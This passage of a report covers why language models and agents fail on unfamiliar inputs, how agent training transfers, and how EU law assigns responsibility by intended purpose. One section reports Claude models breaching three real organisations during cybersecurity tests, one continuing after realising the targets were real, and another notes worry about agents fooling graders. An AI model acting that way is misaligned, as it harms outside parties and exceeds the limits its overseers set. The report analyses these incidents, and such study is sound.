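| Encoding a message with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

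The differences are large, but they don't reveal a boundary. Messages with a shift of 12 are rare on the web, but they do occur. GPT-4 also made many errors on common material, getting nearly half of the probable messages wrong and 58% of the sentences in the most common kind of Pig Latin. McCoy and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that would be hard for GPT-4, because they couldn't study what affects its errors if it made none.

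McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found a narrower gap when they repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the same task, such as forming acronyms from the first letters of words (100%) or the second letters (99.9%). The difference returned on harder tasks, such as sorting a list in which every word began with "i", where o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than reverse order. Its accuracy at decoding shifted messages still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 also tended to write more reasoning before it gave an improbable answer.

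Both models are now old, and newer ones may find these tasks trivial. The effect could still appear on harder tasks, as it did with o1 after disappearing on easy ones.

McCoy and colleagues had to judge rarity from Internet text in general, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) acknowledges that any claim that an input is OOD for a closed model has to rest on public evidence that such material is scarce. In the benchmark, models solve 80 programming problems in five esoteric languages, which programmers mostly invent as curiosities. GitHub, the largest public store of code, has between 340 and over 60,000 times as many projects in Python as in each of these languages. In principle, each language can express any program that Python can, so the problems remain solvable even though the models are less familiar with the languages.

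A low score on esoteric programming languages would reflect both their unfamiliarity and their difficulty. Many of them are awkward on purpose, and an experienced programmer would also make more mistakes in them than in Python. McCoy and colleagues' comparison of shifts of 12 and 13 separates the two effects better, because neither shift is harder for a person who counts along the alphabet.

### Tasks built to be new

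Language models' scores on deliberately new tasks have risen, so models do not fail whenever a task is new. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra had scored 62.7%.

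The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. With another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. Since the model was the same, unfamiliarity with the environments cannot explain the 37-point difference. Failures under the standard harness may have depended more on how much of the game the model could keep track of.

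The rise from March to September could have happened because Astra is better at working out unfamiliar rules, or because its training data included many similar games, which would have made the environments less new to it than they were to earlier models. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without seeing the data. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that developers no longer need the test items to prepare for a test, because they can create training data from a description of the kind of task. Training data may also contain copies of test items by accident. A search of Olmo 3's training data found reworded versions of every problem in one benchmark.

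shash42 also argues that people should stop treating "out of distribution" as a fixed category, because models generalize to different extents depending on how far a question is from what they have learned. The experiments fit this view better than they fit a sharp line. Accuracy on shifted messages fell gradually as the answers became less probable, and in the OLMo experiment the frequency at which a task became learnable depended on the size of the model. Even distance is not the whole story, however. Ran-Milo and colleagues' models did worse after training on exactly the right difficulty than after training on easier problems.

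### Failures on familiar material

Models also make mistakes about things that their training data cover well, sometimes because of that coverage. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes "imitative falsehoods", in which a model repeats a popular misconception that it learned from its training data. For example, an oversimplified story about a historical event may be far more common on the web than an accurate account. The more often the story occurs in the training data, the more likely the model is to repeat it.

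A model can learn falsehoods that it made up itself. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tested whether a model would come to prefer its own earlier invention to the truth. In 39 of its questions, the options included both the correct answer and something the model had previously made up. Before training, the model chose the correct answer in 27 cases and the invention in 8. After one pass through the training data, it chose the correct answer in 15 and the invention in 14. The sample is small, but the model clearly shifted toward its inventions, which is the opposite of what one would expect if failures came only from gaps in the data.

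Models sometimes fail to use a relevant fact they have learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) discusses the "reversal curse", in which a model that learned a fact in one direction cannot answer a question that asks for it in the other. For example, a model might be able to name a singer's mother but not the mother's famous child. The training data contained the answer to the second question, though perhaps not in the same wording.

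The same paper cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that even a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things are true, should be expected to produce some invented facts. The proof sets a minimum rate of invention for certain classes of facts. These errors can occur even when the question is ordinary.

Models can also rely on facts they already know instead of the input they are given. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on questions about tables of real-world facts, then changed the facts and repeated the questions. Models could often read a single cell correctly from the altered table, but on questions that required several steps, they tended to fall back on the facts they knew, and accuracy dropped. Stronger models did better on the multi-step questions, but they still did worse with the altered tables than with the originals.

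A conflict between the prompt and the model's knowledge best explains these failures. A developer could call the table OOD because its false entries are unusual, but that label leaves out the role of the model's knowledge. The wording of the question is unchanged, and the tempting wrong answer comes from facts that the training data covered well.

### Four combinations of coverage and failure

Language models can succeed or fail both on inputs their training covered and on inputs it didn't, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine whether they fail. All four combinations occur even in experiments where the researchers chose all the training data. In the table, an input counts as covered if the training data included puzzles of the same length or problems of the same difficulty.

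| | Mostly succeeded | Mostly failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | Four-letter puzzles after training on four-letter puzzles: 100% correct (Zhao and colleagues) | Problems of difficulty 20 after reinforcement learning on that difficulty alone: 43% correct (Ran-Milo and colleagues) |
| **Not covered** | Problems of difficulty 20 after training on difficulties up to 17: 79% correct (Ran-Milo and colleagues) | Five-letter puzzles after training on four-letter puzzles: 0% correct (Zhao and colleagues) |

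A looser measure would move the examples in the bottom row to the top, since the training data contained puzzles and problems of the same general kind. Both failures would then be on inputs the training data covers.

We can reasonably attribute the model's failure on the five-letter puzzles to OOD input, because the same model solved every four-letter puzzle and the two sets differed only in length. McCoy and colleagues could similarly attribute failures to rarity because they compared common and rare versions of one task. Both comparisons changed the input's familiarity and little else. Showing only that an input was unfamiliar doesn't establish why the model failed, because it might have failed on a familiar one too.

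The developer whose chatbot told a woman on warfarin that a mouth gel was safe would need a comparison of this kind. The developer could use the same wording to ask the chatbot about a range of rarely discussed warfarin interactions and about others that are equally serious but much more widely discussed. If the chatbot did badly on the rarely discussed interactions but got nearly all the well-known ones right, a lack of coverage in the training data would be a plausible explanation. If it also missed the well-known ones, the developer would have to look for another cause, such as training that rewarded reassuring answers.

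Even a convincing comparison would not show that the failure was unforeseeable. Before testing GPT-4, McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would do worse on some tasks because those tasks were rare. Failures on recent events are even easier to anticipate, because developers know when they stopped collecting training data. According to the hallucination survey, models give outdated or invented answers about events after that date.

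## What happens to the training distribution when a model acts as an agent?

The user gives an agent its first instruction, but nearly everything the agent reads after that is the result of its own tool calls.

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks an agent to cancel a customer's duplicate order. The agent searches for the customer, and the shop's software shows two identical orders. If the agent cancels one, it next sees an account with one order. If it cancels both, it sees an account with no orders, which a careful clerk doing the same job would never see. How often that screen appears therefore depends on who is using the software.

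### The probability of a trajectory

A trajectory is the full record of one run. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write it as an instruction $u$ followed by pairs of an action and the observation that came back, $(a_0, o_0), \dots, (a_T, o_T)$. Let $h_t$ stand for all the pairs before step $t$. The probability of the whole trajectory is then a product:

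$$P(\tau) = P(u)\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid u, h_t)\, E(o_t \mid u, h_t, a_t)$$

The factor $P(u)$ is how often users give that instruction. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a_t$, given the instruction and everything that has happened so far. A developer can compute it from the model's token probabilities. The last factor, $E$, is the probability that the environment responds with observation $o_t$. In the simulations Xi and colleagues used, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, but on the live web, prices change and other people edit the same files, so the same click can lead to different pages.

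The formula also gives the distribution of what the agent has in front of it at each step. If $d_t$ is the probability of reaching a given history by step $t$, then

$$d_{t+1}(u, h_{t+1}) = d_t(u, h_t)\, \pi_\theta(a_t \mid u, h_t)\, E(o_t \mid u, h_t, a_t)$$

Because the policy appears in this equation, replacing the model can change the inputs even if the users and the software stay the same. Suppose that in 90% of runs the shop's first agent opens the page of order dates before it cancels anything, and its replacement does so in 10%. The page goes from a common input to an uncommon one.

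A given agent therefore has an exact distribution of inputs in a given environment with a given mix of instructions, but the shop's software has no such distribution by itself. Zhao describes a similar effect in training on human preferences. Raters judge the responses of one version of a model, but training on their judgments produces a new version with a new distribution of responses. The harder the developer optimises, the more often the model may give responses unlike any the raters saw.

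This makes old records a poor test of a new agent. In the Meta study *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) note that data from deployed agents mostly consist of one attempt per task, made by a different version from the one in training. A developer can give the new agent these recorded histories and see what it does next, but this doesn't show how often the new agent would reach the same situations.

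The better test is to run the new agent from the start. If the developer draws tasks at random from real instructions and runs each one separately in a copy of the real environment, each run is one independent item. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the share of runs that fail, just as it did to the share of misclassified slides. The result holds only as long as the copy behaves like the real environment.

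### How errors compound

A developer can train an agent by imitation, which means recording an expert's runs and training the model to take the action the expert took at each step. The records cover the situations the expert reached, so they may contain little about situations that arise only after a mistake.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a bound from Ross and Bagnell (2010) on how much this can cost. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each worth at most one point, and the learner has a probability $\varepsilon$ of choosing differently from the expert at each step. Up to a constant factor, the learner's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most

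$$\min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}$$

The square comes from the assumption that the learner may never get back on track. A mistake at step $t$ can then cost the points for that step and all the later ones, which is $H - t + 1$ points. Adding up these losses, each with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon (H - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon H (H+1)}{2}$$

With a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each of 100 steps, the expected loss is at most about 5 points. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the expected loss would be 0.1 points.

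The same arithmetic shows how likely a long run is to meet something unfamiliar. If an agent has a probability $p$ of entering an unfamiliar state at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability that it does so at least once in $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - p)^T$$

For $p = 0.001$, the chance of meeting at least one unfamiliar state is about 1% over 10 steps, 9.5% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. The developer of an agent for 1,000-step tasks should therefore expect most runs to include an unfamiliar state, though nobody can say which one.

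An agent that enters such a state can still recover. If it recovers nine times out of ten, its chance of getting stuck is 1 in 10,000 at any step and 9.5% over 1,000 steps. Xi and colleagues describe two agents that at first failed to answer a question using a search engine. The one trained on search tasks made its queries more specific and recovered, while the one trained on household tasks kept sending nearly the same query and never found the answer.

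The bound describes the worst case, and error can grow more slowly or more quickly. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that a learner can avoid the quadratic growth if it knows how the environment responds to each action, which is realistic for a board game but not for the web. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions vary continuously, as they do for a robot arm. The exponential result matters less for an agent that acts by writing text, because it chooses from a finite set of tokens.

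Reinforcement learning reduces the problem by letting the agent practise, so the training data include some of the states it will have to recover from after its own mistakes. But the agent can only practise in environments that the developer has built or can use safely.

### Training in simulated environments

Developers now train agents in large collections of simulated environments. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build these environments. An environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website, a spreadsheet program or a code repository. It comes with one or more tasks, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and an automatic grader that scores each attempt.

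A copy of a website costs around \$20,000, though one interviewee mentioned about \$300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Each task usually costs another \$200 to \$2,000. The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, and office work is growing quickly. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers choose tasks that are valuable and easy to measure.

The mix of tasks also depends on the model being trained, as with Olmo 3's reinforcement learning prompts. An agent learns nothing from a task that it always or never completes, so several interviewees wanted tasks that the agent completes at least 2% or 3% of the time. Developers may drop a task once the agent completes it in about 70% of attempts. Like pretraining text, the resulting set of tasks is not a sample from any wider population.

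The copies have faults too. One researcher complained of many buggy websites that are useless for training. Interviewees worried most about agents that learn to fool the grader without doing the task.

Published collections are growing. *EnvSched* (2026) lists one with 85 environments, another with 191 and a third with 1,000.

### Transfer to other environments

Xi and colleagues tested whether agents can use what they learn in such simulations elsewhere. They trained each agent by reinforcement learning in one of five environments, then tested it in all five. The table shows average scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model.

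| Training environment | WebShop (shopping) | SearchQA (web search) | TextCraft (crafting game) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | BabyAI (grid world) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
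| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training the model in one environment raised its score there by an average of 41 points, but raised its score in the other environments by only 3.4. The model generalized much better to harder tasks than to new environments. Training it only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

In one case, training an agent in BabyAI lowered its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list. This dependence did no harm in BabyAI, so testing the agent there could not have revealed it.

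Liu and colleagues at Meta found more losses than gains when they trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B in one environment at a time. Its success rate in ALFWorld fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after training in WebShop, and its success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% after training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The model had reached 34.4% in WebShop after brief training there, so part of the second fall must be forgetting, and the result isn't a clean test of transfer.

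Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that similarity between environments is a poor predictor of how well training transfers. Tasks in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, are much like the household tasks in ALFWorld. Yet a model scored 13.0% in SciWorld after training on Sokoban and only 10.0% after training in ALFWorld, both down from 18.0% before that training. They think transfer depends more on how much information an environment presents and how much planning it requires. Adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training usually improved its performance in other environments. They tested only four environments and one family of models, and they call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

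Training in more environments generally helps. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that training in 10 environments severely damaged performance, probably because the agent overfitted to them, while training in 100 improved it greatly and training in 526 improved it further. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four benchmarks rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. About half of that gain came from one web-search benchmark, and improvement slowed after 500 environments.

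### Transfer to new tools

Office agents often have to use tools created after their training. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) says that an agent must understand such a tool's documentation instead of repeating memorised calls. The survey distinguishes tests on new tasks, new tools and new environments, since an agent might pass one kind and fail another.

The largest experiment on new tools had more hopeful results. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 64 simulated apps containing 10,472 tools, along with 458,752 tasks. They trained 849 models on different selections to imitate a stronger model's successful runs, then tested them on benchmarks with different tools and tasks. A run counted as a success only if the agent reached the goal without making unintended changes.

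Training on the full collection raised success rates on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark with 457 tools, from 26.4% to 77.0% for a 9-billion-parameter model and from 61.5% to 81.5% for a 27-billion-parameter model. Every training task used a single app, but AppWorld's tasks can involve several, so the agents also learned to handle combinations of apps that were absent from these training tasks.

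The best mix depended on the amount of data. With 64 to 512 tasks, models did best when all the tasks came from eight apps. From 4,096 tasks upwards, they did clearly better when the tasks were spread over 64 apps. But the mix mattered less than the total amount of training. With 32,768 tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 56.2% after training on a mix with more apps and more varied databases, and 53.0% after training on a mix with fewer.

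These results are compatible with the weak transfer in the smaller studies, because Szot and colleagues used far more varied training data, with apps covering broad categories such as shopping, music and messaging. AppWorld's tools were new, but many were probably similar to those in the training data. Data quality also mattered. The same 9-billion-parameter model's score on AppWorld fell from 26.4% to 20.8% after training on another large collection, which Szot and colleagues describe as relatively simple. Their tests also leave out users who change their minds or need to answer questions, as happens in real office work.

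It is hard to draw a boundary around an agent's training distribution from this evidence. *EnvScaler* (2026) compared descriptions of its training and test environments and found that the gains from training did not depend mainly on how similar the environments were. Together with the Sokoban result, this suggests that a developer who judges similarity by subject matter may draw the boundary in the wrong place. Running the agent in a new environment is a more direct way to find out whether its training carries over.

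### Users adapt to the model

Users' instructions, the factor $P(u)$ in the formula, can also change in response to the model. Suppose a coding agent often breaks large programs. Its users learn to ask for small changes, so the developer's records come to contain mostly small requests. If the developer builds training tasks from those records, the next agent is trained heavily on small changes. When users find it more reliable, they start to give it larger jobs, which the records hardly contain.

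Some developers do use such records. Barber and Denain cite Cursor, a coding-tool company, as one that can turn user data into training tasks. Liu and colleagues add that collecting, processing and training on data takes so much time and computing power that developers can include only a limited range of tasks. The training data will therefore tend to lag behind what users are doing.

This effect probably varies between products, because daily users have more chance to learn an agent's weaknesses than one-time users. But a developer who releases a more capable agent can reasonably expect some users to give it longer and riskier tasks than they gave the last one.

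### Three breaches during safety tests

When an agent causes harm, it can be difficult to say what was unfamiliar, as a recent case shows. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the breaches in six.

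In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. When the models reached real systems, they mostly treated these systems as part of the exercise.

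The first review missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in tests built by the same partner. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Accounts of the July disclosure differ on what went wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*, wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment, which suggests they defeated a barrier. Anthropic says the models used an open connection and did not deliberately try to escape. It considers the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. An outside specialist quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* likewise pointed to the gap between the assumed and actual configuration.

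The environment, the factor $E$ in the formula, differed from what Anthropic expected. Anthropic had run exercises of this kind since February 2025, so the instruction was not unusual. The real systems may not have looked unusual to the models either, since such tests often include realistic details. The same actions in a sealed simulation would have harmed nobody, so a detector that checked only for unfamiliar text might have flagged nothing.

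The most important departure from the plan was in how people had set up the environment, whatever a court would decide about foreseeability. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems they were allowed to attack. People can take all of these precautions without knowing the training distribution.

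The set-up doesn't explain everything, because the models responded differently from one another to evidence that the targets were real. One worked out that the prompt's statement was false and that it had reached a real organisation's systems, but continued anyway, so the false statement can't fully explain its behaviour. Another considered the possibility that the targets were real but rejected it. The newest stopped, though Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner. These were different exercises, not a controlled comparison, so they don't show that newer models are safer.

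## What is the intended use of a system offered for almost any task?

Safety law has long relied on what a company tells buyers a product is for to determine what the company must test and which accidents it is responsible for. If the company states the purpose clearly, a court can decide whether a customer used the product as intended without knowing anything about its training data.

Companies often advertise general-purpose models for almost any task. This makes it hard for intended use to provide the dividing line that the models' training data do not.

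### Product law and the purpose of a product

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, illustrate the European approach with geotextiles, permeable fabrics that engineers use to reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer must follow one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams. Purpose also matters in sales law. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised. The seller had offered it for competitions, and it was too tall to enter them, though most buyers wouldn't have cared about the difference.

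A maker's duties usually extend to some uses it did not intend. A chair manufacturer can expect people to stand on its chairs to change a light bulb, but it has much less reason to expect someone to ride one down a ski slope.

The EU's AI Act adopts both ideas. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider is generally the company that develops the system or has it developed. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

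The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and scoring people's credit among the uses that make a system high-risk. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it in detail, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database, all before putting it on the market.

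Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. If it is high-risk, the provider must also consider the risks of foreseeable misuse. A company that can foresee teachers grading essays with its chatbot may therefore still argue that the chatbot is not high-risk, because grading is not its intended purpose.

The intended purpose also affects what a provider has to do. In the drafts that Boine and Rolnick analysed, the provider had to test a high-risk system only as far as its purpose required. The training data needed statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system was meant to be used. A company that sold a tissue classifier to every hospital in Europe would be unlikely to meet this requirement with slides from only three of them. The requirement makes sense because the stated purpose identifies a population that the data should represent.

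### Systems without a single purpose

Boine and Rolnick argue that these rules assume a company chooses a purpose and then builds a system for it. The developer of a general-purpose system builds it first, and customers find uses for it later. In one of their examples, researchers used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS had a narrow purpose and used only a handful of variables, but a language model with no such purpose could do the same sensitive job.

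They see two obstacles for a provider that wants to comply. The provider does not know during development whether anyone will use the system for a high-risk purpose. Even if it assumes someone will, it can't choose suitable data or set an accuracy target without knowing the particular use and the people affected. A geotextile manufacturer can follow one standard for roads and another for dams, but a general-purpose system has too many possible uses for its provider to follow a separate standard for each.

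The first obstacle is less serious than it sounds. A provider can't list every use of a chatbot, but it only needs to consider the high-risk ones, which lawmakers have listed. Boine and Rolnick's summary of the original proposal has 21 entries, including assessing students and selecting job applicants. A provider can check which of these uses its customers are likely to try. The second obstacle is harder to overcome because each entry covers many situations. For example, good results in grading history essays in English are weak evidence that a system can grade mathematics in Finnish.

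Lawmakers changed their approach several times. In November 2021, the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, proposed treating general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose. Offering one would then have triggered no duties, and anyone who used it for a high-risk purpose would have become its provider. In May 2022, the Council proposed most of the high-risk duties for providers whose systems might be put to such uses, unless they explicitly excluded those uses in the instructions. Boine and Rolnick thought providers could simply have added such an exclusion to their terms. In November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a text that left the details for later.

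The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues quote its definition, which covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the company brings them to market. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission added a rough test, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Neither the definition nor the test requires anyone to define a training distribution.

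The Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is built on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT is an example. The Act's rules for these models require documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but whether a chatbot built on such a model is high-risk still depends on the chatbot's intended purpose.

### When a broad offer includes high-risk uses

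The European Commission addresses this question in paragraph 12 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. It starts with everything the provider publishes about the system or agrees with customers, including advertising, contracts, the usage policy and technical documentation. It then asks whether these materials present the system as broadly applicable and whether they consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses.

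If a provider presents a system broadly and without consistent limits, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies especially to uses that the system is capable of and that a provider could reasonably expect. The provider would gain little by showing that the training data contained hardly any school essays, because the test concerns what the system can do and how the provider describes it.

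Under paragraph 12, a provider also cannot exclude a use through its terms of service alone if its examples, product positioning or overall presentation effectively promote that use. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials. This closes most of the loophole that Boine and Rolnick saw in the Council's text of May 2022.

A chatbot's terms of service might forbid using it to grade pupils. If the company's website shows a teacher marking essays with it, the exclusion fails. If the company also tells schools not to use it for grading on its website, in the manual and through its sales staff, the exclusion should hold. The case is harder if the website promises help with "any task at work" and never mentions schools. The company has not promoted grading in particular, but it has stated the limit only in its terms of service. The requirement of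 consistency suggests that this exclusion would fail too.

The Act gives good support for the rule on exclusions, since its definition of intended purpose covers sales materials and public statements as well as instructions. The rule on broad presentation is easier to challenge. A provider could argue that the Act refers to uses the provider has specified, and that "any task" specifies none. It could add that the Commission is treating foreseeable misuse as intended use, although the Act defines the two as mutually exclusive. The Commission could reply that an offer to help with any task includes help with grading.

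The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They may still influence enforcement. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* predicts that national regulators will use them as a benchmark.

The draft guidelines could also change. The consultation was originally due to end on 23 June 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the deadline. The Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

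The duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as grading and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, confirms both dates. Legal 500 adds that systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption may not help chatbot companies for long if they keep replacing the underlying models.

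### One company's advertising and its usage policy

Well before the draft appeared, some providers had begun to limit their exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*. Paragraph 12 requires comparing such policies with everything else a company tells customers.

For example, OpenAI named helping faculty with grading and feedback among the uses of ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, when it announced the product in May 2024. The company's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid automating high-stakes decisions in education and other sensitive areas without human review.

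The two documents are compatible, since a lecturer can ask ChatGPT for a grade and then check it. Requiring human review assumes that people will use the system to help make such decisions, so it does not exclude grading. Legal 500 notes that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement in a decision does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. If OpenAI offered the product in Europe with the same description after December 2027, a regulator following the draft would have good reason to treat grading as an intended use.

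OpenAI might still have a defence for some kinds of help. The Act makes an exception for certain systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, though not if they profile people. A tool that puts essays in alphabetical order might qualify, but it would be harder to argue this for a tool that proposes the grade.

### The teacher who grades with a chatbot

On another reading of the Act, the person who uses a general-purpose system gives it its purpose. Lenhart and colleagues take an example from a 2025 version of Boine and Rolnick's work, in which a schoolteacher decides to evaluate pupils with a language model. The company made a system that can write and analyse text, but the teacher alone chose this use.

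Article 25 of the Act gives this reading some support. A person who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, and the article expressly includes general-purpose systems. Data Protection Report applies the rule broadly, saying that organisations can become providers by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or by building an agent to sift CVs. Lenhart and colleagues, however, consider it unclear whether the teacher or the school would become a provider.

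Hacker and Holweg defend a similar division of responsibility in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They regard a system's output as the joint product of the company that developed the model and the customer who adapted it. In their view, the developer generally can't be held liable for risks that arise solely from how a customer applies the model, with exceptions such as when the developer failed to give adequate instructions or to warn of known limitations.

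They also propose a way to separate the developer's contribution from the customer's. The developer would keep an unmodified copy of the model, and if that copy behaved well on standard tests, it would be reasonable to blame the customer's changes or particular use. This works well when a customer has retrained the model on faulty data, because the comparison isolates the effect of the retraining. But the teacher changed only the prompt, so a good result on standard tests would be weak evidence about the company's responsibility for bad grades unless the tests included grading.

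Article 25 and paragraph 12 are more consistent than the two readings suggest, because the teacher can only change the system's purpose if grading was not already part of it. If the company presented the chatbot as suitable for everything, or showed teachers using it to mark essays, then on the Commission's view grading was already an intended use, and the company remains the provider of a high-risk system. If the company clearly and consistently excluded grading, the school has changed the purpose and may have to take over the provider's duties. The company's own materials therefore largely determine who is responsible. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify this.

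Each result has practical problems. A school knows its pupils and what the grades will be used for. But Boine and Rolnick point out that to meet the requirements, a customer would need access to the training datasets and critical information about the model, and would usually have to fine-tune it. They doubt that schools and other local bodies have the resources, and think such users might ignore the law, as many organisations did with the EU's data protection rules.

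The company has the technical knowledge, but Lenhart and colleagues warn that it may not predict every high-risk use. They think it would probably have to train and tune a separate model for each use it does predict, so its models would no longer be general-purpose. That may overstate the burden, because a company could test one model on several kinds of grading and publish the results, tell schools not to use it for the kinds it does badly, or restrict the system technically.

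Legal 500 reports that the Digital Omnibus amends Article 25 to specify what information, technical access and assistance the original provider must give a customer who becomes the provider, and that breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. This should make it easier for a large employer to take responsibility for a recruitment tool built on someone else's chatbot. An individual teacher would probably still lack the time and expertise to use the information.

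Lawmakers have stopped relying on the intended purpose for one kind of harm. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break this rule even if it designed the system for something else, provided that such material is a reasonably foreseeable result that people can reproduce without significant technical changes, and that the system lacks adequate safeguards. The maker of a general-purpose image generator therefore can't avoid the ban by saying that customers chose the purpose. A business that only uses the system breaks the rule only if it uses it to make such material.

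### Compensation for injuries

The AI Act mainly regulates what companies do before and while they offer a system. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers compensation for people harmed by defective products, including software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

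A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, a court considers how the maker presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. This includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse caused by a machine operator's momentary lapse of concentration. Merely excluding a use in the terms of service is therefore unlikely to protect a chatbot company if many customers predictably ignore the exclusion.

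The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, with some limits. A pupil who received an unfair grade would usually have no claim under it, but the woman who had a serious bleed after a chatbot told her that a mouth gel was safe to use with warfarin might.

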